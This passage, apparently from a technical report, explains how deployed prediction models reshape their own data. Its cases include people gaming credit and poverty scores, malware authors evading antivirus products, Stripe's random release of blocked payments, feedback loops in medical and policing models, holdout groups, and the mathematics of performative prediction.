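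Adaptation harms a prediction mainly when people adapt by different amounts. If everyone made ten extra calls, the researchers could subtract ten from each count without losing accuracy. But Björkegren and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as one at the 10th. A high number of calls could therefore reflect either a high income or skill at gaming the formula. The adjusted formula relied less on behaviour that was easy to change. It cut the penalty for each outgoing text from 0.40 to 0.11 cents, but the reward for each outgoing call only from 0.63 to 0.54 cents.

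Few operators can run such an experiment before they deploy a model, but they could ask people how easy each signal is to fake. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compared measured costs with answers to hypothetical questions. In the experiment, the number of outgoing calls was about 14 times as costly to change as the number of outgoing texts, but the ratio based on the answers was only about 1.4. An operator who relied on the answers would have ranked the two signals correctly but trusted texts far too much.

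There are several reasons not to apply the 23 percent figure to a fraud detector. The participants were ordinary people who risked no punishment, and staff had discussed with them how to change each kind of behaviour. Each challenge lasted a week and paid a few dollars. The underlying model was weak, since phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income. A professional offender has more time and more to gain, but must discover the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a man who studied a phone lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in one day. The algorithm's average accuracy over those months would have given the lender little warning.

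### Colombia's poverty score

People can adapt to a score that describes someone else. In the 1990s Colombia's government began to score households from 0, the poorest, to 100, using a fixed formula rather than a model that retrains on new data. The formula weighted answers about housing, education, family and utilities. Urban families with a score of 47 or lower could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the scores of about 18 million people whom local governments had interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

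Local officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. A sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47, with many more families just under the limit than just over it. Camacho and Conover also looked for places where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97 percent scored below 47 and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, which means that whoever cheated usually changed the answers rather than the score, and that a check that only recalculated scores would have missed most of the cheating.

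Camacho and Conover had no control group that never learned the formula, but they ruled out the obvious alternative explanations. Scores were distributed smoothly around 47 in separate household surveys, where nobody gained from a low score, and local governments had not shifted their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods. People therefore almost certainly manipulated the scores once they knew the formula, though it is less clear who did so. Families could hide their possessions, but the break was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that politicians seeking votes were involved. Björkegren and colleagues, citing the published version of the study, put the cost of the manipulation at 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

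Households also adapt without help from officials. Björkegren and colleagues describe research in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. Most people still didn't lie about owning a television, even though it would have been easy.

A payment fraud detector also depends on data that other people supply. A dishonest merchant or bank employee who knows which details lower a score can enter them on an offender's behalf, and a model trained on the offender's own habits would miss this.

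### Malware authors

Malware writers have an advantage over most fraudsters because they can often test a defence in private. They can run an antivirus product on their own computers and try again as often as they like, whereas someone with a stolen card may lose the use of it after one failed payment.

Early antivirus products mostly looked for signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known malware. Malware writers responded by altering their programs so that the patterns no longer matched. Antivirus companies then added checks on what a program does, and later added classifiers trained on large collections of files. Malware writers tested their programs against those as well. Some paid for services such as Scan4You, which told customers whether antivirus products recognised their malware. In 2018 an American court sentenced an operator of Scan4You to 14 years in prison.

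Customers had little reason to pay for such a service unless they meant to change or hold back whatever the products caught, so they were clearly adapting. The effect of this adaptation on any one detector is harder to establish. The number of new malware variants is a poor measure, because software can produce thousands of them automatically and a good detector may catch them all. A drop in detection from one year to the next is also ambiguous, since new malware may differ from old for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as a new operating system or a new way to make money.

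### The size and speed of adaptation

How quickly people adapt seems to depend mostly on whether they know the rule. Participants in Kenya who saw the formula gamed it within a week, while the man who defrauded the phone lender needed months to work out its algorithm. Enforcement can also teach people the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a Chilean ban on selling an endangered fish, in which more enforcement could help vendors learn how the inspections worked and get better at evading them. Similarly, an issuer that blocks payments more often gives offenders more examples to learn from. The British and American card figures are too coarse to show whether offenders need weeks or years to change their methods.

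The measured effects are moderate. A loss of 23 percent under full disclosure with coaching is serious, but much smaller than in the simulation by Dalvi and colleagues, where the ordinary filter ended up missing all the spam. Unlike the simulated spammer, real people adapt imprecisely and many don't try, which suggests that models assuming perfect responses overstate the typical damage. Such models may still describe the worst case fairly well, since a few skilled offenders can do most of the harm.

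None of these studies measures how much accuracy a deployed payment fraud model loses because offenders respond to it, rather than because of seasonal changes, new products or gaps in its training data. The size of the effect therefore remains largely an assumption. A fall in recall does not by itself show that offenders have learned the rule. The payments company Stripe, for example, concluded that adaptation was not the main cause of the decline in one of its models.

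## How acting on predictions hides or changes the outcomes

Blocking a payment can prevent a fraud, but it also removes the payment from the data used to train the next model. At Stripe, which processes online payments for hundreds of thousands of businesses, this harmed a fraud model more than fraudsters' adaptation did. Michael Manapat, who then managed a product group at Stripe, explained the problem and how the company dealt with it in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018.

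### Stripe's second model

According to Manapat, at the end of 2013 Stripe trained a model on payments from January to September and tested it on payments from October. It left out the last two months because cardholders need time to notice a fraud and dispute it. The model did well on the October data, so Stripe began to block every payment that scored above 50. A year later, Stripe trained and tested a new model on payments from the same months of 2014, with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model did much worse in testing and also did badly in production.

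Manapat agreed that offenders learn to avoid a model, which engineers often blame for such a decline, but said that this did not explain so dramatic a fall. The first model had been blocking payments throughout 2014, and a blocked payment never gets a label, so the frauds that remained in the data were mainly the ones it had missed.

One typical warning sign of fraud is a connection through a service that hides the buyer's location. If the first model blocked nearly all the frauds that showed this sign, the few payments with the sign that it let through would be mostly honest. A second model trained on those payments would learn to treat the sign as harmless, and once it replaced the first model, the obvious frauds would go through again. Manapat gave no figures for the decline and did not say how Stripe had ruled out adaptation by fraudsters, so his diagnosis rests on his judgement as an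 insider.

Because of missing outcomes, an operator with ordinary records can also work out what a stricter threshold would have done but has to guess about a more lenient one. Suppose Stripe blocks payments that score above 50, and a business complains that it is losing good customers. Stripe might consider raising the threshold to 70, but it has no outcomes for payments between 50 and 70, so it can't tell how much fraud it would let in. Lowering the threshold to 40 is much easier to assess, because the payments between 40 and 50 went through and have labels.

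### Random release

Stripe's solution was to let through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise block and wait for their outcomes. Manapat illustrated this with invented figures for a million payments, of which 100,000 score above 50. Stripe lets through a random 5 percent of those, or 5,000.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments with a known outcome | 900,000 | 5,000 |
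| Frauds among those | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated frauds in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Of the released payments, 4,000 are fraud, or 80 percent, which is the detector's estimated precision. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so the detector flagged about 80,000 frauds. It missed 10,000, so its recall is about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89. To make these estimates, Stripe has to let the 4,000 flagged frauds through.

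When Stripe trains its next model, it applies the same multiplication by giving each released payment a weight of 20 and every other payment a weight of 1. Without the weights, the training data would have 14,000 frauds among 905,000 payments, a fraud rate of 1.5 percent instead of the true 9 percent. Only 29 percent of those frauds would score above 50, compared with 89 percent of all frauds, so the new model would again learn too little about obvious fraud.

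In inverse-probability weighting, the operator gives each payment that goes through a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that it would go through. On average, each payment then counts p × 1/p = 1 time, as it would if the operator blocked nothing. The method works only if p is above zero for every payment, because no weight can make up for a kind of payment that the operator never lets through.

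Random release lets an operator observe the outcomes of payments that people attempt. It provides no information about frauds that offenders have given up on, because those never reach the detector. The operator would have to estimate separately what would happen if it switched the detector off.

### How much to release

Releasing the same share of payments at every score is wasteful. If 99 of every 100 payments with the top score are fraud, an operator that releases 100 of them pays for 99 frauds to discover one honest customer. Near the threshold, the model is less certain, so each release costs less on average and the operator learns more from it. Manapat recommended a release rate that falls as the score rises, until perhaps one payment in 1,000 or 10,000 goes through at a score of 100. He compared it to a budget. A risk team might allow the engineers to lose $10,000 a month to fraud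 on purpose, and the engineers should spend most of it near the threshold.

A falling release rate also continues to deter fraud. In the earlier example, an offender earns £200 from a successful fraud. With a flat release rate of 5 percent, that offender would make £10 on average from an attempt with no disguise. That is roughly the price of a stolen card number, which Manapat put at $5 to $20.

When release rates vary, so do the weights. Manapat's worked example comes down to four payments with known outcomes:

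| Score | Probability of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Honest |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Honest |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Fraud |

The payments that score above 50 have a total weight of 9, and fraud accounts for 5 of it, so the estimated precision is 5/9, or 56 percent. All frauds together have a weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83 percent. Using the same four payments to test other thresholds, blocking above 40 would have given 60 percent precision and 100 percent recall, and blocking above 62 would have given 100 percent precision and 83 percent recall. With enough payments, an operator can test any number of thresholds and new models on one set of records, whereas an ordinary A/B test divides live payments between two models and compares only those two.

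Releasing fewer payments makes an operator's estimates less certain. With 5,000 released payments, the 80 percent precision estimate has a sampling error of about 1 percentage point either way. If Stripe released one in 1,000 instead, it would let through only about 80 frauds, but the error would be about 8 points. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many releases.

Very large weights also make the estimates unstable. When Stripe first charted its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the lines jumped up and down. A single released payment with a weight of 10,000 could shift the estimate on the day it entered the window and again on the day it left.

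The usual error calculations also assume that payments are independent, but fraudsters often try a card several times in a row. At a flat release rate of 5 percent, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through. Manapat addressed this by deciding once per checkout session whether to release or block all of its payments.

Releasing some flagged transactions at random also makes it easier to recognise when offenders adapt. Once the data are reweighted to account for the frauds missing because of blocking, those gaps can't explain a further fall in recall, so the operator has more reason to suspect that offenders have adapted or that something outside the system has changed.

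### Counting every blocked case as fraud

Many operators fill in the missing outcomes more cheaply by recording every case they block as fraud, which *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes as common practice. The researchers, most of whom worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, tested the effects on more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1 percent of them fraudulent. They trained a model, labelled as fraud everything it flagged, moved forward a month and trained the next model on the result. At each of four steps, they set the threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5 percent of honest applicants, a limit that banks often impose to avoid losing customers.

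According to the true labels, the models flagged far more honest people than that. Among older applicants, the false-positive rate rose from 8 percent at the first step to 30 percent at the last.

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and it blocks every application its model flags and labels it as fraud. If the model flags 5 percent of honest applicants, the bank wrongly labels 4,950 of them as frauds. The bank also labels all 1,000 real frauds correctly, because the ones it fails to block come to light later. More than four in five of its fraud labels are therefore wrong.

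The bank won't notice its false-positive rate rising, because it now measures false positives only among applicants the previous model didn't flag. If the next model flags everyone the previous one would have flagged, plus 5 percent of the remaining honest applicants, its real false-positive rate is almost 10 percent. A third model built the same way has a rate of over 14 percent, though the bank still measures 5 percent.

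Pombal and colleagues also tried giving older and younger applicants separate thresholds, chosen so that both groups had the same false-positive rate in testing. In production, the gap between the groups still tended to widen as wrong labels accumulated. Discarding old training data brought the apparent and real rates closer together but seemed to increase the disparity between the groups. The experiment assumed that nobody corrects wrong labels. A bank that lets rejected customers appeal would catch some of the errors, though probably not those affecting people who go to another bank.

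### Which insurance claims to investigate

Acting on a prediction prevents a card issuer from seeing the outcome, but an insurer has to act, by investigating a claim, to find out whether it is fraudulent. Insurers typically investigate the highest-scoring claims and never the lowest-scoring ones. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) argues that a model updated on such investigations may never learn to recognize fraud, however many claims the insurer investigates.

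In one simulation, an insurer received claims with two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The log-odds of fraud were θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and both true weights were 1. The insurer started with estimates of 2 for θ₁ and 1 for θ₂, then investigated 1,000 claims and updated its estimates after each. When it always chose the claim with the highest score, every claim it investigated had both features equal to 1. The insurer could learn only the sum of the two weights from such claims. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit them as well as the true weights, but would give a claim with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 an 82 percent chance of being fraud when the real chance is 73 percent. The insurer's estimates settled on wrong values.

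Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. Under this rule, the insurer in the same simulation investigated a variety of claims, and its estimates approached the true weights. Statisticians call this property consistency.

They have not proved that the randomised rule is consistent. They conjecture that a rule is consistent if the investigated claims keep varying enough to separate the effects of the different features, and they leave the proof to future work. Revelas's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Consistency and Randomization in Machine Learning and Fraud Detection* (2025), traces the project to a collaboration with the insurer Achmea and also describes the rule only as "conjectured to be consistent". The evidence for the rule comes from simulations, since a fair test on real claims would need a sample that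 an insurer had investigated at random.

An insurer can provably update its model with the standard formulas, without special weights, if it chooses claims using only what it has already observed. This works because choosing claims by their features doesn't change how likely a claim with those features is to be fraudulent. The proof assumes that the model has the right mathematical form, which real models seldom have. The insurer still needs weights to estimate totals such as recall.

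Randomising which claims to investigate can reduce the amount of fraud an insurer finds. For example, an insurer might have time to investigate only one of ten claims, where one has a predicted fraud probability of 40 percent, another 20 percent and the other eight 5 percent each. If the predictions are right, investigating the top claim uncovers fraud 40 percent of the time. Choosing a claim at random, with each claim's chance of selection equal to its predicted fraud probability, does so only 22 percent of the time. The insurer could limit the loss by randomising only a small part of its investigations.

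### When treatment changes the outcome

When a hospital treats a patient, it observes only the outcome with treatment. That changed outcome then enters the data for the next model, which Fybish and Susnjak call an outcome feedback loop in their review.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same warning signs, 300 would suffer a serious complication without treatment. A model flags all 1,000, doctors treat them, and only 100 suffer the complication. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will estimate the risk for such patients at 10 percent instead of 30. Doctors who trust the new estimate may then leave similar patients untreated, and the complication rate will rise again.

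Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in 2019, warning that medical models would become victims of their own success. They recommended modelling the treatments along with the outcome. A reply by Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, agreed about the problem but argued that this solution was insufficient. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model that simply takes treatment as an input may estimate that treatment increases risk. Sperrin and colleagues recommend estimating each patient's risk if doctors do not intervene, using statistical methods designed for questions of cause and effect. Those methods are harder to apply than ordinary prediction, particularly when a patient's condition and treatment influence each other over time.

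A single round of retraining can greatly reduce a model's performance. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues that used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two American institutions. In the simulation, a model that predicts death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of surviving patients whom the model correctly classes as low-risk.

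Using one model can also make the data less reliable for building another. In the same simulation, a model that predicted death lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity when the researchers built it after a different model was already in use. If doctors prevent sepsis, for instance, they also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the link between a patient's early symptoms and death. A card issuer that uses one model to catch stolen passwords and another to score payments could have the same problem. The sizes of these losses depend on what the researchers assumed about how doctors and patients respond. Vaid recommended that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

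When a model's prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment, retraining makes the model predict even lower survival. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. A model puts the patient's chance of survival at 9 percent, but the hospital reserves a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10 percent chance. The patient doesn't get the machine and dies. The next model is trained on many such deaths and gives similar patients a lower chance of survival.

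Measured accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model helps, as with the readmission and mortality models described earlier. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a decline in a model's ability to rank patients by risk can even be a sign of benefit. In the example of the 1,000 patients, treatment reduced their risk from 30 to 10 percent. If other patients also had a risk of 10 percent, the model's scores would no longer separate the two groups by risk, because treatment had worked.

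### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crime in the areas they patrol, so retraining the software on the new records can make a flagged area look worse. By contrast, retraining a medical model after successful treatment makes the flagged patients look safer.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to its recorded crimes, and records any crime discovered there. If the areas' crime rates are equal, the long-run division of patrols depends on the initial records and on chance, so the software never detects that they are equal. If a visit uncovers crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in the other, the officer eventually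 spends all of the time in the second area, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime would put the officer there only 52 percent of the time.

The runaway effect can take a very long time to develop. Leaving chance aside, the worse area's records grow as the 1.1th power of the better area's. If both areas start with equal records, the better area's total must grow about 58-fold before the worse area receives 60 percent of patrols, and more than three-billion-fold before it receives 90 percent. With discovery rates of 10 and 20 percent, ninefold growth is enough for the worse area to receive 90 percent. When areas are nearly alike, biased initial records and early luck are a greater practical danger than the runaway effect.

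Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so they weaken the loop. Suppose two areas have crime rates of 10 and 20 percent, so that the safer area has 33 percent of the crime. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives that area 27 percent of patrols if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, but only 9 percent if discovered crimes have 90 percent of the weight. The loop should therefore be strongest for offences that residents seldom report, such as drug crime. Ensign and colleagues cite Lum and Isaac's 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland, in which the commercial software PredPol kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods and its predictions diverged from the true crime rate.

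Weighting each discovered crime by one over the probability of a visit corrects the records, as it does at Stripe. If an area gets a tenth of the visits, each crime discovered there counts ten times. Ensign and colleagues show that a police force can prevent the runaway effect by changing only the data it feeds into the software. Their model assumes that patrols do not deter crime. If patrols do deter it, recorded crime could fall where officers go, and the software would err in the same direction as the hospital's model.

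### Holdout groups and their size

Stripe can let through a single payment it would have blocked and observe the outcome. A hospital can't isolate a score's influence as easily, because doctors weigh the score with everything else they know about a patient, and nobody records how much it mattered. The hospital could instead randomly choose a holdout group of patients whose doctors receive no score and provide the usual care, then train its next model on these patients alone.

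Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn against relying only on patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors usually have reasons for leaving a patient untreated, so these patients don't represent the rest.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compared using a holdout group with keeping an old model unchanged and with retraining on everyone. They assumed that risks keep drifting and that a more accurate score prevents more harm. Under these assumptions, avoidable harm grows at least in proportion to the population N with either alternative. With a holdout group, and more frequent retraining in larger populations, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). At that rate, a population a thousand times larger would have about a hundred times as much avoidable harm, rather than at least a thousand times as much.

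A larger holdout group produces a better model but leaves more people without its benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost of a group of n people as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per person with a score trained on n people. Each person added to the group forgoes a benefit of k₁ − k₂(n) but slightly improves the score for the other N − n people. The best group size is where these two effects balance.

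To find it, the operator needs to know how quickly the model improves with more data, which it can estimate by training on samples of different sizes. In a simple case, k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost that remains with unlimited data and a measures how much a shortage of data hurts. The best size is then

n = √[aN / (k₁ − c)]

The best size for the holdout group grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large. For a service with a million users, where a perfectly trained model would save £0.10 per user and *a* is £1,000, the best holdout group has 100,000 people, or 10 percent of users. With 100 million users, it would have a million people, or 1 percent.

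In the smaller service, a holdout group of the best size makes costs about £19,000 higher than if a perfectly trained model were used for everyone. A group of 50,000 would raise that difference to £24,000, but a group of 150,000 would raise it only to about £20,700. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise advise erring on the large side, because a model's performance drops quickly when it is trained on too few people.

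The researchers applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to help decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, the best holdout group was about 10,271 of the 400,000 pregnancies (90 percent confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method, which assumed less about how the model improves with data, gave 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same for both sizes, 8,172 and 8,164, so finding the exact optimum matters little. The researchers had no access to the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves, so the figures mainly illustrate the method.

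A holdout group can also show whether a score helps patients. If patients whose doctors see the score fare no better than those in the holdout group, the hospital has little reason to keep using it. But the comparison is unreliable if doctors learn from the scores they see and apply the same reasoning to holdout patients. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other reduces that risk.

### The objection to withholding a prediction

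A doctor who has an accurate score would normally be expected to use it when treating a patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that withholding the score from a holdout group conflicts with this duty, because it puts the interests of the population above those of some patients. The patients in the group also gain little from this, since the better model is ready only after doctors have decided on their care.

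Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to have a holdout group also harms patients, because the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, while a holdout group confines the loss to a few people. Chislett and colleagues add that patients in the holdout group can still receive every treatment available to others, and that their doctors still use their own judgement. These arguments are persuasive only where a hospital has no better way to update its model. If it keeps detailed records of treatments and why doctors chose them, the causal methods that Sperrin and colleagues favour might produce a good model without withholding the score from anyone. Chislett and colleagues consider such records impractical in most British healthcare settings.

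Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them might predict poorly for everyone else. A random draw from all patients avoids this bias and spreads the burden fairly, but it works only if the hospital doesn't ask for consent. Drawing whole hospitals at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but standards of care then differ between hospitals. Chislett and colleagues note that British hospitals don't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model in their care. They think withholding one may be ethically different, since it serves other people's interests.

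The severity of the possible harm matters more than the method of selection. Chislett and colleagues argue that consent would not justify exposing even a volunteer to serious danger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable in some settings, and that operators there must use a worse model. They see a stronger case for holdout groups where usual care already works fairly well and mistakes are not life-threatening, as with tooth decay.

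By that standard, releasing a suspicious card payment is usually easy to defend, because the cardholder can dispute it and get the money back. In the process Manapat describes, however, the shop has to return the money, so a payment company that releases fraudulent payments to collect data ought to compensate the shop. Releasing a payment to a suspected investment scam is much harder to justify, because the victim could lose their savings and may not get all of them back.

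## The mathematics of performative prediction

When offenders adapt to a detector, or treatment prevents the outcome a model predicted, the data depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues expressed this dependence as a mathematical function. They used it to work out when repeated retraining converges to a single model, and how close that model is to the best one available.

### The distribution map and performative risk

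Training a model means choosing its parameters, such as the weight a detector gives to each feature of a payment. Here θ is the list of parameters, and z is a case's features and outcome. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on case z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that all cases come from one fixed distribution, D, and looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, called the risk.

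Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result when the model with parameters θ is in use. For a card issuer, D(θ) describes which payments people attempt under a given detector, how offenders disguise theirs, and how often each kind of payment turns out to be fraud. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

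Because θ appears twice, changing the parameters alters both the predictions and the cases the model has to predict. Standard training methods account only for the change in the predictions.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An operator can check for stability by collecting data under the current model, training a new one and seeing whether it does better on those data. Optimality is much harder to check because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the operator would need to know how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs, even though better ideas may exist outside.

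Under the distribution map, the same model always produces the same data, whatever model the operator used before. The map also leaves out drift from outside causes and the time the data take to settle after a change of model, which Kehrenberg and colleagues put at hours for road traffic and possibly years for loan applicants. The theory assumes that the operator can observe complete cases from D(θ). A card issuer that blocks payments doesn't have such data, and would have to release some payments at random and weight the results to approximate them.

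### A coin that responds to predictions

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. There are two kinds of coin, labelled x = 1 and x = −1, and the model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability is

1/2 + μx + εθx

The number μ sets how much the two kinds of coin differ without the model's influence, and ε sets the strength of the feedback from prediction to outcome. Let both be 0.2. If the model predicts 50 percent for every coin (θ = 0), coins with x = 1 land heads 70 percent of the time and the others 30 percent.

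An engineer who fits a model to those results gets θ = 0.20, which predicts 70 percent when x = 1. Using this model adds 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 to the probability, so those coins now land heads 74 percent of the time. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, which raises the rate to 74.8 percent, and the next round gives θ = 0.248. Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model's prediction for coins with x = 1 matches the 75 percent rate at which they land heads, so retraining no longer changes the model.

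The stable model is still not the best one. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. The optimal model assigns an 83.3 percent probability of heads to coins that land heads 76.7 percent of the time.

If ε is −0.2, predictions are self-defeating. Retraining overshoots in alternating directions, moving from 0.20 to 0.16 to 0.168, and converges to 0.167. The optimum is 0.143. The table shows results for coins with x = 1; those for the other coins mirror them.

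| Feedback | Model | θ | Predicted heads | Actual heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | Ordinary | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| ε = 0.2 | Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| ε = 0.2 | Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |
| ε = −0.2 | Ordinary | 0.200 | 70.0% | 66.0% | 0.2260 |
| ε = −0.2 | Stable | 0.167 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.2222 |
| ε = −0.2 | Optimal | 0.143 | 64.3% | 67.1% | 0.2214 |

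The optimal model does better despite its inaccurate probabilities because squared error also depends on how unpredictable the coins are. If a coin lands heads with probability p and the model predicts q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term measures the coin's unpredictability and is largest for a fair coin. With ε = 0.2, the optimal model's exaggerated predictions add 0.0044 to its error through the second term, but they also push the coins further from 50 percent, which reduces the first term by 0.0086.

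### Making people more predictable

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of lowering the loss "steering". Steering moves the data to where prediction is easier, while learning finds the model that best fits the current data. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the risk on the current data from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but once the coins respond, the risk drops to 0.1833. An operator who compared the two models on existing records would therefore reject the optimal one.

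Steering coins is harmless, but the same mathematics applies to people. Suppose that heads means defaulting on a loan, and that a higher predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate. With the stable model, 75 percent of the riskier applicants and 25 percent of the safer ones default. With the optimal model, 76.7 and 23.3 percent do. The optimal model predicts better because it exaggerates the difference between the two groups and thereby widens it, which harms the riskier applicants by making more of them default.

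A loss function that measures only accuracy also doesn't account for which outcome people end up with. Perdomo gives an example from the 2025 work on randomised forecasts, in which the probability of an event is always 0.01 away from the forecast, on the side nearer to 50 percent. Forecasts close to 50 percent almost match the event's probability but have a squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible here. Forecasting either 0 or 1 reduces the error to 0.01, the lowest possible. If the event is a default, 1 percent of people default when the forecast is 0, and 99 percent default when it is 1.

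Now suppose that predictions are self-defeating. Heads means returning to hospital, and patients with a higher predicted risk get more follow-up care. The stable model predicts a 66.7 percent risk for high-risk patients, while the optimal model understates their risk at 64.3 percent. Under the optimal model, these patients get less care and return slightly more often, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. A hospital that chose between the models by accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that prevents fewer readmissions among the patients most at risk.

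A stable model can still cause harm. The stable lending model raises the default rate among riskier applicants to 75 percent, from 70 percent under a uniform forecast. Stability means only that the predictions come true, which is also the case for the self-fulfilling prophecies Merton warned about.

Steering is not always harmful. A card issuer wants to steer offenders away from fraud. Perdomo notes that the loss can reward a desired outcome as well as accuracy, so an issuer could define it as the money lost to fraud plus the cost of wrongly blocked payments. Deterring fraud would then lower the detector's loss. Whether steering is ethical depends largely on what the loss function counts and who bears the harms it leaves out.

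An operator's potential gain from steering depends on its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions, the gain from using the optimal model instead of one that merely fits the current data is at most a constant times this power, so a firm with none can only learn from the data and gains nothing by steering. In a simple model they discuss, even with only two firms, neither has performative power if their services are interchangeable, because customers can switch. Someone wrongly flagged by a detector that every bank uses cannot avoid it by switching banks.

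### Why retraining can settle down

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated retraining, or "repeated risk minimisation", converges to a stable model. Training adjusts the parameters by following the gradient, the slope of the loss as the parameters change. The conditions limit how strongly the data affect this slope and how strongly the model affects the data:

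- **The loss is β-smooth.** If a case changes by some distance, the gradient changes by at most β times that distance. A small change in the data therefore cannot pull training sharply in a new direction.
- **The loss is γ-strongly convex.** As a function of the parameters, it is shaped like a bowl that curves upward by at least γ everywhere. It has a single lowest point, and at a distance d from that point the gradient is at least γd.
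- **The distribution map is ε-sensitive, with ε less than γ/β.** If the parameters change by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other.

Under these conditions there is exactly one stable model, θ_PS, and after k rounds of retraining from a starting model θ₀,

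‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

where the double bars denote distance.

The proof compares what happens after the operator deploys two different models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the model produced by retraining on D(θ), and G(φ) the model produced by retraining on D(φ).

1. By sensitivity, the two sets of data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. By smoothness, the average gradient at any given point therefore differs between them by at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
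3. Consider the point G(φ). It is the lowest point of the loss on D(φ), so the gradient there is zero on that data. On D(θ), the gradient at the same point is then at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
4. By strong convexity, that gradient is at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to G(θ), the lowest point on D(θ).

Putting the last two steps together gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖

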